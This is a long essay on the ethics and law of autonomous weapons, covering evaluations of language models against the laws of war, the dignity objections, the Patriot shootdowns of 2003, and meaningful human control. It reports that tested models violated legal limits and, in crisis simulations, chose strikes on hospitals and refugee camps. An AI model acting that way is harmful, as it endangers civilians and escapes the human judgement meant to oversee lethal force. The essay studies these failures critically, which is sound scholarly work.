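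Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites for 27%. Models that identified more of the legal limits also complied with more of them, which suggests that most violations involved limits the models had not identified. Arkin's governor could fail in the same way, since a prohibition on attacking hospitals cannot protect a hospital that the software has not identified as one.

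The results for small models matter because a drone cannot use a large model in a distant data centre while the enemy is jamming its radio link. The small models usually took about half a minute to respond, and the limit was five seconds. Compressing them as far as possible made them faster, but they still met the limit less than 15% of the time, and one model's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%.

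The 92% comes from tests on written descriptions, so it does not measure how reliable a weapon would be. The models did not have to work out from a camera image who was a combatant. Three of the nine models under test also did the grading, though each had only one vote. The scores leave out scenarios that a model refused to answer. Comparing the models with people would require giving officers the same scenarios and grading their answers in the same way. The specialists' checklists also turn proportionality into a list of items, which Schwarz doubts anyone can do.

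Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied which targets models choose to attack during a crisis. He ran 90 simulations, each with one model controlling six countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and three other civilian targets. At least one country attacked a civilian target in 16.7% of the simulations with Gemini 2.5, about a third of those with GPT-4o and 66.7% of those with Llama 3.1.

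These rates would sound less severe if they were given per decision. Llama made an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, out of as many as 252 choices, or about 1.4%. But a commander who bombs a hospital once in a war still commits a grave crime. The average expected civilian harm from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall warns that these values are rough estimates from a few historical attacks and are useful only for comparing models. He tested ordinary commercial models, not military versions, and does not claim that each turn had a correct answer.

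### When fewer errors mean more deaths

Even if machines clearly outperformed people in tests like these, the results would show only how often machines err per attack. The number of lives saved also depends on how many attacks the army makes, as it does in Simpson and Müller's case for such weapons. In the following invented example, people attack the wrong target in 4% of their attacks and a machine does so in 2%. Each error kills two civilians.

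| Attacker | Attacks | Error rate | Deaths per error | Wrongful deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 4% | 2 | 8 |
| Machine | 100 | 2% | 2 | 4 |
| Machine, with twice as many attacks | 200 | 2% | 2 | 8 |
| Machine, with three times as many attacks | 300 | 2% | 2 | 12 |

With the same number of attacks, the machine saves four lives. If it is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, it kills four more people than human soldiers would have. The break-even point is 200 attacks, because a machine with half the error rate kills as many people in twice as many attacks. To kill fewer people in 300 attacks than humans would in 100, its error rate would have to be below about 1.3%. If each of its errors killed three people instead of two, the break-even point would fall to about 133 attacks.

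More attacks would kill more bystanders lawfully as well as in error. The people in Arkin's taxi would not count as victims of an error, because the governor took the risk to them into account when it approved the attack. If one attack in twenty lawfully killed a bystander, 100 attacks would kill five bystanders and 300 would kill 15. The governor evaluates each attack separately and has no limit on total bystander deaths, so it could approve all 300.

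The machine might still save lives overall if the extra 200 attacks replaced an artillery bombardment that would have killed 30 civilians, or ended the war a month earlier. A fair comparison would therefore cover a whole campaign, including the attacks that would not have happened without the machine.

Weapons that are cheap and keep a country's own soldiers safe may also lead to more wars. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued in 2017 that if fewer soldiers die or come home traumatised, governments lose one of their main reasons to avoid war, and will use force more often without democratic checks. For example, if a war would kill 1,000 civilians and has a 10% chance of happening, the expected number of civilian deaths is 100. A weapon that halves the deaths in that war still increases the expected number if it raises the chance of war above 20%.

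Riesen replies in the Blog of the APA that the objection applies equally to remotely piloted drones and to anything else that makes war safer for soldiers, so people who accept drones cannot use it against autonomous weapons alone. He adds that the extent to which safer weapons encourage war is an empirical question, and he thinks critics have offered too little evidence that autonomous weapons would be different.

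A remotely piloted drone needs a crew, so the number of trained crews limits how many drones an army can fly at once. Software that chooses targets removes that limit, and the number of attacks then depends mainly on how many drones factories can build. This is a reason to expect more attacks once a war has begun, though it does not prove that governments will start more wars.

Without evidence, Riesen cannot assume that the number of wars will stay the same any more than his critics can assume that it will rise. That dispute may never be settled, because nobody can observe how likely a war would have been without a certain weapon. Attacks are much easier to count, so an army that claims its machines save lives could publish how many attacks they make each month and how often they go wrong.

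## A perfectly reliable weapon and the objection from dignity

Suppose an army published those figures for ten years and nobody could find a wrongful attack in them. The army's drone attacks only people the law allows it to attack. It holds fire when someone surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and it never causes excessive harm to civilians. Its engine occasionally fails, but the drone makes fewer errors of every kind than the best soldier. The army attacks no more often than it would have with infantry. Before each mission, a colonel signs for the drone and accepts the blame for whatever it does.

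The drone finds an enemy sentry eating breakfast on a ridge, beside a mortar that his unit will fire at a town later that morning. No civilians are nearby, and no one could reach the ridge in time to capture him. The drone kills him. A human sniper could lawfully have done the same, so if the killing wronged him, it must be because a machine selected him as the target.

Nobody can build this drone today, and in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* Leveringhaus (2022) finds it hard to see how a machine could ever judge who is a combatant. He still assumes such a drone for the sake of argument, to separate objections to killing by machine from objections to machines that work badly. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins use a similar test in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where an in-principle objection would have to count even against a weapon that won a just war with the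 fewest possible casualties on all sides.

Critics often say that such a weapon would violate human dignity, but appealing to dignity does little by itself to settle the question. Leveringhaus points out that people appeal to it both for and against assisted suicide. At least four arguments go by this name or a similar one, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### A human decision for every death

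Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether machines can choose targets properly, and then whether they should. Heyns, a South African lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, held that machines should not have the power to choose targets even if they chose better than people.

Heyns starts from the human right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. A killing is arbitrary if it breaks the laws of war, and Heyns argues that it is also arbitrary if no human being has considered whether it is necessary. He takes this premise from the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), who argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that distinction, proportionality and necessity all presuppose human judgement. Asaro concludes that armies have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has determined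 "in each and every case" that this is legitimate. The colonel has no authority to kill without thinking, so she cannot give that authority to the drone.

Heyns compares the drone to a mandatory death penalty. A legislature that requires judges to sentence everyone convicted of a certain crime to death has condemned people it knows nothing about. Human rights lawyers widely regard this as a violation of the right to life, even though a judge who was free to choose might have passed the same sentence. Heyns also thinks people would reject a computer as a criminal judge even if lawyers could not tell its rulings from a human judge's.

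These comparisons make Heyns's demand clear, but they also show how far it goes beyond present law. A defendant gets a hearing, but the laws of war, as Heyns acknowledges, let a commander attack enemy soldiers as a category without establishing that each one is dangerous. Heyns therefore has to show that armies owe enemy soldiers more individual consideration than they now receive.

Heyns also asks for less than Asaro does. He wants human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot. The colonel may meet Heyns's requirement by studying the ridge and concluding that the men on it must die to protect the town. If "each and every case" means each person killed, Asaro would require more.

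Heyns connects this to dignity through the idea that every person is separate and irreplaceable. The drone registers the sentry only as an object that fits a description. Human Rights Watch similarly objects that algorithms reduce people to data points, and *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that this dehumanisation affects the people who kill as well as those who die.

### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow looks for the problem in the relationship between the sentry and whoever kills him. He draws on Thomas Nagel's argument in "War and Massacre" (1972) that anything we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a subject. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing. If she killed the gunner's children to make him give up, she would be using them to get at him.

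Sparrow's argument has three premises. An attacker may kill an enemy only within a relationship of respect, which includes recognising that the enemy might have a right not to be attacked. Only persons can have such a relationship. When a machine chooses the target, no person decides whether the enemy lives or dies. If all three are true, the objection holds however accurate the drone is.

Sparrow himself doubts the third premise. If the drone is a tool, the relationship is between the colonel and the sentry. The colonel does not know who the sentry is, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates does not know whom she is killing either. Sparrow would have to credit the drone with some agency to say that it interrupts the relationship, and he suspects that at least some weapons now in development will have none.

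Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating a dead enemy causes the enemy no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and over time. He thinks that sending a robot to kill someone now expresses a similar contempt, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. On this version of the argument, the colonel does have a relationship with the sentry, but a disrespectful one.

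This also lets Sparrow answer people who say that a missile kills the sentry in the same way whether a robot or a helicopter crew fires it. The colonel sends the robot rather than firing the missile herself, so the robot is her means of killing, and a means of killing can be disrespectful.

Sparrow admits that appealing to convention makes the case weaker than critics would like. Skerker and colleagues object that weapons widely regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which the drone does not. People who answer a survey about killer robots may also be imagining robots that make mistakes. An army can obey customs about corpses with almost no sacrifice, whereas giving up this drone would mean more civilian deaths. If the people who feel revulsion at the drone are not the ones who will die without it, their revulsion is only a weak reason not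 to use it.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that the problem lies in the machine's mind, or its lack of one. One of their two arguments is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, a claim familiar from the debate over Arkin's governor, and that no machine can therefore exercise it.

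In the blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015), Danaher replies that a machine may not need such a list, since it could learn from examples or simulate a human brain. The premise about rules also matters less for the perfect drone, which by stipulation does what a person of good judgement would allow. Danaher imagines a soldier with good moral judgement who is slow and misreads what he sees, so he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It would be strange to choose the soldier because he has better moral judgement.

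Purves and colleagues therefore rely more heavily on their argument about reasons. A tradition in just war theory going back to Augustine requires soldiers to fight with the right intentions. Acting for a reason requires something like beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness. A machine has none of these, so it cannot kill for the right reasons. To show why this matters, they imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. Most people would be reluctant to send him, even if his country's cause were just and he shot only lawful targets.

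Two of these philosophers, Purves and Jenkins, later recognised a weakness in the argument. In their article with Skerker, they point out that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. A drone therefore lacks the desires that make the racist disturbing. If most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern for good motives would favour replacing them with drones.

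It is also unclear whether bad motives wrong the person who dies. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing, one concerned with the killer's intentions and the other with whether the target has become liable to attack. In the second tradition, the racist may be a bad man and still do the sentry no injustice. Anyone who uses the argument from reasons against the drone therefore has to defend the first tradition.

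### What soldiers give up

Skerker and colleagues argue that the wrong is a violation of the sentry's own rights. They start from the moral equality of combatants and use a kind of contract to explain how two armies can shoot at each other without violating anyone's right to life.

Skerker and colleagues explain it by analogy with the police. A tourist has to obey police officers in a foreign country because they protect the people there, and she owes those people some support. She therefore gives up her right not to be arrested, but only to officers who follow the rules. Soldiers likewise give up their right not to be attacked, but only to enemy soldiers who obey the laws of war, and in return they may attack those enemies. Soldiers don't sign an agreement to this effect, but Skerker and colleagues think we can treat volunteers as having agreed, because each side needs this permission to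 protect its own people.

The argument against the drone then runs:

1. A soldier gives up his immunity only to beings who can owe him duties in return.
2. To owe such duties, a being must understand the value of human life. A person learns this from having plans of her own and knowing that she will die.
3. A machine can follow every rule of war without understanding why lives matter.
4. Someone who receives a permission may not pass it on to something that could not have received it.
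5. So the sentry never gave up his right not to be attacked by the drone, and the colonel violates that right by sending it.

Civilian examples make the fourth premise easier to understand. A client who shows her financial records to an accountant has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive may not let his seven-year-old daughter negotiate in his place. Skerker and colleagues say that an army would wrong its enemies in the same way if it sent trained dogs, children or sociopaths to kill them.

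The argument implies that everyone the drone attacks is an illegitimate target, so no improvement in its sensors could make its attacks morally permissible. It also avoids the problem with motives. A soldier need only be able to act for moral reasons, so one who kills in anger is still a party to the contract.

However, Skerker and colleagues justify the contract's terms partly by their benefits to both sides. Soldiers accept the rule of necessity, for instance, because it lets them win battles and spares them pointless violence. A drone that never shoots a surrendering soldier would benefit both sides too, so it is not obvious, on their own theory, why reasonable soldiers would insist on terms that exclude it.

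The argument also depends on the moral equality of combatants, which McMahan rejects. On his view, a soldier who fights for an unjust cause becomes liable to attack because of what he is doing, and he need not have waived his right against attack for anyone in particular. A soldier who fights for a just cause keeps his immunity against both people and machines, so neither soldier has made the contract that using a drone is supposed to break.

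### The freedom not to fire

Leveringhaus rejects the claim that the drone violates the sentry's dignity, but he thinks something valuable is lost when a machine replaces a soldier, because a soldier can refuse an order to kill. Once the drone has selected the sentry, it will attack him, and there is no soldier present who could decide not to.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a girl of about five or six who walked slowly around his team with some goats on a mountainside in Afghanistan. The soldiers later realised that she had been carrying a radio and reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon afterwards. When the team discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her. But the laws of war set no minimum age for a combatant, and Scharre thinks she had made herself a lawful target by scouting for the fighters. A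 robot that applied the law exactly might have killed her.

Lawyers could dispute this, since the soldiers could probably have stopped the girl without hurting her. An army could also program its drones never to attack a child, which would protect the next girl with a radio, but only because someone had foreseen such a case. Heyns describes one that a programmer would be less likely to foresee. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged Allied bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety.

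In Heyns's view, an attack now has to be lawful, and a human being has to be willing to carry it out. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement, so even one that never breaks the law could kill more people. Suppose soldiers meet 100 lawful targets, kill 90, spare 10 out of pity, and kill three civilians by mistake. An autonomous drone that kills all 100 targets and no civilians would have a perfect legal record but would kill seven more people than the soldiers did.

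Whether that is worse depends partly on what the ten would have done next. If they had gone back to firing mortars at a town, the soldiers' mercy could have led to more deaths than it prevented. The discretion that lets soldiers spare people also lets them commit murder, and Arkin's case for machines depends on how often soldiers do that.

Leveringhaus accepts that enemy soldiers have no right to mercy. He concludes that the loss of human choice raises the standard an autonomous weapon has to meet, but that a weapon could meet it by saving enough lives.

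### Shells and missiles

A mortar shell is no more capable of respecting its victim than an autonomous weapon is. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey (2018) includes among the critics of the dignity argument, doubts that a weapon's autonomy makes much difference to the dignity of the person it kills.

Leveringhaus develops the comparison by separating two choices. The colonel chooses to kill enemy soldiers on the ridge, and the drone chooses which soldier to kill. A mortar crew leaves the second choice to chance, because it fires at a position and who dies depends on where the soldiers are standing. Leveringhaus asks why, if this does not violate the dignity of the soldier who dies, it should be worse for a machine to choose him.

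The reply defeats the complaint that the drone treats the sentry as a set of numbers, since a mortar crew may know nothing about him except a grid reference. It also seriously weakens Sparrow's original argument, as he recognised. But he notes that the comparison can count against existing weapons too. Many people are already uneasy about mines and killing strangers from far away, and thinking about robots may give them more reason to be.

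Skerker and colleagues reply that the mortar crew, not the shell, does the targeting, whereas the drone targets people by itself. The contract argument therefore still holds, because it is about who has permission to target the sentry. But it implies that a crew respects the contract when it shells the ridge without knowing who is there, while a colonel violates it by sending a machine that first checks whether the sentry is trying to surrender. This is odd if respect means considering the facts that make it permissible to kill someone, because a shell cannot take any of them into account.

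Sparrow's appeal to convention also still holds, since people may attach a meaning to robots that they do not attach to shells. Leveringhaus's point about mercy holds in a weaker form, because a gunner can refuse to fire but cannot change her mind once the shell is in the air.

### Soldiers who do not reflect

NATO pilots in the Kosovo war of 1999 dropped bombs from about 15,000 feet on coordinates they had received in advance, and then flew home. Leveringhaus doubts that they were thinking mainly about the value of human life. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a broader version of this point in "The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons" (2023), arguing that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and reasons calmly, and that psychologists have shown how little real people resemble him.

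Heyns could fairly answer that soldiers who kill without thinking are failing in a duty they still have. But if soldiers rarely fulfil that duty, sending them in place of the drone will rarely give the sentry the consideration that Heyns thinks he deserves.

The contract argument is less vulnerable because it requires only that the person who kills has a certain capacity, not that he uses it. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees the people he kills but can still grasp what he is doing to them. A critic could ask what the sentry gains from a capacity that the officer never uses. Leveringhaus probably has the best answer, which is that someone who is able to reflect might do so when it matters, and even a small chance of mercy is worth having.

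Other critics think the difference is risk. *Applying AI on the Battlefield* (Reichberg and Syse, 2021) discusses the view that soldiers' honour depends on sharing danger with their enemies, and that an army gives this up if robots fight for it. But the pilots over Kosovo were in far less danger than the people below, so this objection also applies to much warfare without autonomous weapons.

### What people under attack would choose

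People living near a battlefield might prefer the drone. Sparrow discusses a similar claim by the historian Brian Williams, who argued that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were much more destructive. If the people in danger prefer the weapon, it seems presumptuous to reject it for the sake of their dignity.

Sparrow calls this consent coerced because the army is in effect telling civilians that it will endanger them with either robots or frightened young soldiers, when they have done nothing to deserve either. He is right that their choice cannot justify the attack, but it may still be good evidence of which weapon treats them better. If a kidnapper asks his hostage whether she wants a blanket and she says yes, her answer does not excuse the kidnapping, but he should still give her the blanket. Similarly, if an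 attack is otherwise justified and is going to happen, using the weapon that civilians fear more would not seem respectful to them.

The sentry's preference is harder to guess. He might want the drone, because it would never shoot him while he was trying to surrender. Or he might want a human enemy, who could see him eating breakfast and decide not to shoot. Heyns puts great weight on the hope of such mercy. He accepts that soldiers seldom have a real chance to appeal to an enemy's humanity, but he thinks removing that chance completely would make the world bleaker for everyone.

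This reply weakens any version of the objection made on behalf of civilians, but it has less effect on the claim that the drone wrongs the sentry. It also doesn't answer Leveringhaus's argument, because the sentry has a reason to want an enemy who can relent, even if he has no right to one.

### The colonel's own reasons

The colonel can have reasons for the killing even if the drone has none. She can understand the value of a life, agonise over the order and launch the drone only because the town will otherwise come under fire. Her defenders could therefore argue that the decision to kill is hers, that a responsible person has considered the killing and acted for the right reasons, and that the drone is only her means of carrying it out.

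Skerker and colleagues use their fourth premise to reply that the colonel has permission to attack the sentry herself, but not to hand the task to something that could not have received that permission. Critics respond that a simple drone is a tool, so the colonel does the killing, while a drone sophisticated enough to obey the laws of war must understand the value of life, in which case soldiers could give up their immunity to it as well.

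They accept that a simple weapon is only a tool. They reply that a sophisticated one could obey the law as well as people do without any moral understanding, because it would misidentify fewer objects and react faster, which would make up for its lack of judgement. This shows that a machine can behave well without being a moral agent, but not that such a machine is more than a tool, which they also need to show.

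How well the colonel's reasons cover the sentry's death depends on her order. If she sends the drone to this ridge for the next half hour to kill the soldiers manning the mortar, she has thought about the sentry's death about as carefully as an officer who orders a mortar barrage, and perhaps more so. Heyns could accept that, and Purves and colleagues would have trouble naming a reason she lacks. But if she tells the drone to search a whole province for a month and kill any enemy soldier it finds, she has no reasons that concern the sentry in particular. She does not know whether he will be there or whether his death will still serve a purpose. The drone is the same in both cases, but the arguments from deliberation and from right reasons are much stronger against the second order.

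Asaro could object to both orders if he requires a judgement about each person. The contract argument also applies to both. But when the order covers only half an hour on one ridge, it is hard to explain why the drone counts as targeting the sentry while a homing missile would not.

The colonel cannot show mercy in advance, however. She can decide that killing the sentry is justified, but she cannot see him at the moment of the attack. An operator who watches through the drone's camera and can call off the attack could still show him mercy. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* holds that people also preserve respect when they decide whether to act on a decision-support system's output.

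### A reason, a prohibition or a ban

What remains of the objection could support the claim that there is a moral reason not to use the drone, that using it is morally wrong even when it would save lives, or that the law should ban it. Each of these claims needs different premises.

The easiest claim to defend is that there is a moral reason against using the drone. It requires only that something of value is lost when no one at the point of attack can understand or refuse what is happening. Leveringhaus claims no more than this. Purves and colleagues also treat their objection as a serious reason that could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. On this view, an army choosing between the drone and an equally safe alternative with a human operator should choose the one with the operator.

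A prohibition requires a stronger objection. Suppose there is a farmhouse below the ridge, and the only other means of attack is a mortar barrage that would kill the sentry and three people in the house. The barrage would be lawful because of the number of people it would protect in the town. Someone who thinks the drone is forbidden must tell the colonel to order the barrage, or to call off the attack and let the enemy shell the town. The sentry would die in the barrage too, so his complaint against the drone can only be about how he dies. It is hard to believe that this complaint outweighs the lives of three people who would survive a drone strike.

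Heyns believes it can. He says that limits on force depend on more than the number of lives at stake, and that the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival. But the people in the farmhouse have dignity too, so he has to explain why the sentry's claim to a human decision comes before their claim not to die.

The contract argument supports the prohibition better, because it implies that killing the sentry with the drone violates his right not to be killed, while killing him with the barrage does not. His complaint is then about the killing itself. But many people who believe in such rights think that they can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. Skerker and colleagues explicitly leave open whether their objection should prevail over the good that such weapons might do.

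A legal ban does not follow directly from either conclusion. In 2019 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant" and said that international law should prohibit them. Leveringhaus replies that something can be repugnant without being a proper subject for a ban. Lawmakers also have to ask whether states would obey the ban and whether anyone could detect a violation. Conversely, in a post on the Blog of the APA, Riesen argues against a ban for now but does not claim that using autonomous weapons is right all things considered.

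Kahn (2022) calls Asaro's view that dignity requires a ban "Prohibitionism". The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) notes that supporters of this view have a practical motive for preferring dignity to contingent grounds, which may not hold in future. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* therefore makes dignity the main ground for a treaty. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, opposes the idea that states may reinterpret fundamental legal principles to keep up in a technological race. Some governments have used Heyns's reasoning in the Geneva talks, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

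Sparrow shows how a ban could rest on the more modest premise that using robots to kill is disrespectful because people widely regard it that way. A treaty could then turn that shared attitude into a rule. He compares this with the campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions, which had to persuade people that weapons once in ordinary use were unacceptable. On his account, states need not wait to see how well the robots perform, since the objection is to using them at all. But the treaty would lose much of its moral basis if the public came to see the robots as a humane way to fight.

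States could justify a ban even if the perfect drone wronged nobody. Inspectors might be unable to distinguish it from a drone that kills civilians, and every army would claim to have the perfect one. States might then reasonably ban both, just as a city might ban all cars from a crowded street even though some drivers would never hit anyone. This argument depends on evidence about inspection and how armies behave rather than on a premise about dignity.

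The choice of premise also affects which weapons a treaty would cover. If the reason for a ban is that inspectors cannot tell good software from bad, the ban could apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers civilians. Heyns confines his argument to force against human beings, so it gives no reason to ban a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It is less clear whether his argument applies to a drone that hunts tanks. The drone's software looks for vehicles and never selects a person, but the colonel who launches it knows that each tank has a crew.

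## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and what meaningful human control requires

A weapon can kill people even if its software is not designed to detect them. The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces used it to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection and judged that Patriots had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. In the same weeks, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen.

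People were at the controls both times. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot units for more than 35 years, thinks that level of automation suited a nuclear war, in which commanders would accept almost any risk. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

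### One minute over Kuwait

The Tornado was returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March and had just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British inquiry's findings on the next minute.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically with a code, but it received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

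The symbol was wrong because the computer classified missiles partly by how they flew, and its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. A descending Tornado also met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's transponder did not reply because it had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The crew of the battery could also have checked for a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes, and a power failure might have prevented that reply too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see which aircraft were flying where across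 the wider area.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had the power to hold fire, but almost nothing in front of them suggested that they should, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. Their training had also taught them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

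American investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

### An order to get ready

Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". This was supposed to give people a second look at each target.

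On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to their aircraft carrier. According to US Central Command's findings, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and decided that it was the missile's target. Each report made everyone more confident that the other reports were right.

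But the reports were probably not independent. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track", the false path of a ballistic missile. Suppose each battery wrongly reports a missile once in 100 cases. Both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if the same interference causes both errors, in which case the second report adds no information.

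The same problem can arise inside a battery. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, a vice president of Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, explained that two operators confirm targets together while looking at exactly the same display. Both operators therefore see the same wrong information if the display is wrong.

Accounts differ about what happened next. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, said only "Bring your launchers to ready", because he wanted to be prepared. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. When a launcher became ready, the system fired. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot,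 Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire based on false information. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, nobody decided to fire on it, even though people took part at every stage.

### A phrase for what was missing

Military policy already required "positive human control" over systems like the Patriot. Hawley says nobody clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the console.

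Diplomats took the phrase "meaningful human control" from Article 36, a British campaign group. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the group argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" had to involve more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt, which is close to what the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

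In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with making control central to the debate. They think the phrase "meaningful human control" succeeded partly because anyone can understand it, and partly because it is vague enough for governments that disagree to support. It also let diplomats stop arguing about how to define autonomy and discuss what people ought to do.

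The vagueness has a cost. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that people soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". It was then unclear whether they wanted control over weapons, over the functions of selecting and attacking targets, or over each attack. The US Army had plenty of control over the Patriot as a weapon, since it could change the mode, put the launchers on standby or switch the whole thing off. What it lacked was control over two particular attacks. (Diplomats have since tried other wordings.)

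### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a definition of the term that starts from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people can be responsible for their actions even if everything they do has earlier causes, provided that they have *guidance control*, which has two conditions.

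The first condition is that the process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a person in the street who needs help and know that she should go out, but be unable to. She is not fully responsible for her decision, because it does not respond to a reason she recognises. The second condition is that the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this condition, while someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets it and cannot shift responsibility to the coin.

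Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and they adapt both conditions to that process.

The first becomes *tracking*. A system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if her belief would have been different had the facts been different. One of their examples is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well in training, but most of the wolves had been standing in snow, and the software relied on the snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To test for tracking, one therefore changes the facts and checks whether the system's behaviour changes with them.

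The second condition becomes *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. She does not have to be the operator or be present at the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

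Under this account, approving every attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the attack may be fully under her control, which is why she is to blame for it.

### The conditions applied

| Test | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracking the facts:* did the system distinguish this aircraft from a missile? | No. It showed the crew the symbol for a missile | No. Two batteries and the command centre all took it for a missile |
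| *Tracking reasons:* did the system act on what its users cared about? | No. They wanted to spare friendly aircraft, but a faulty transponder and an ordinary descent made one a target | No. Commanders wanted a second look, but on Hawley's account, making a launcher ready fired it |
| *Tracing, understanding:* did those in charge know what the system could do? | The crew had learned to trust it and had little training in false alarms | The tactical director did not know, or forgot, which mode the batteries were in |
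| *Tracing, responsibility:* did anyone who knew the weaknesses also expect to answer for them? | Not clearly. Exercises had exposed the problems with IFF, but nobody had fixed them | Not clearly, for the same reason |

The system plainly failed to track the facts in these two attacks, but it is harder to say whether the Patriot failed the tracking condition in general. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system is perfect and propose setting a reasonable threshold. However, the figures from Iraq support very different conclusions depending on how the failures are measured. Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. By that measure, the Patriot was extremely good at not hitting friendly aircraft. But of the 11 targets it attacked, nine were missiles and two, or about 18%, were friendly aircraft.

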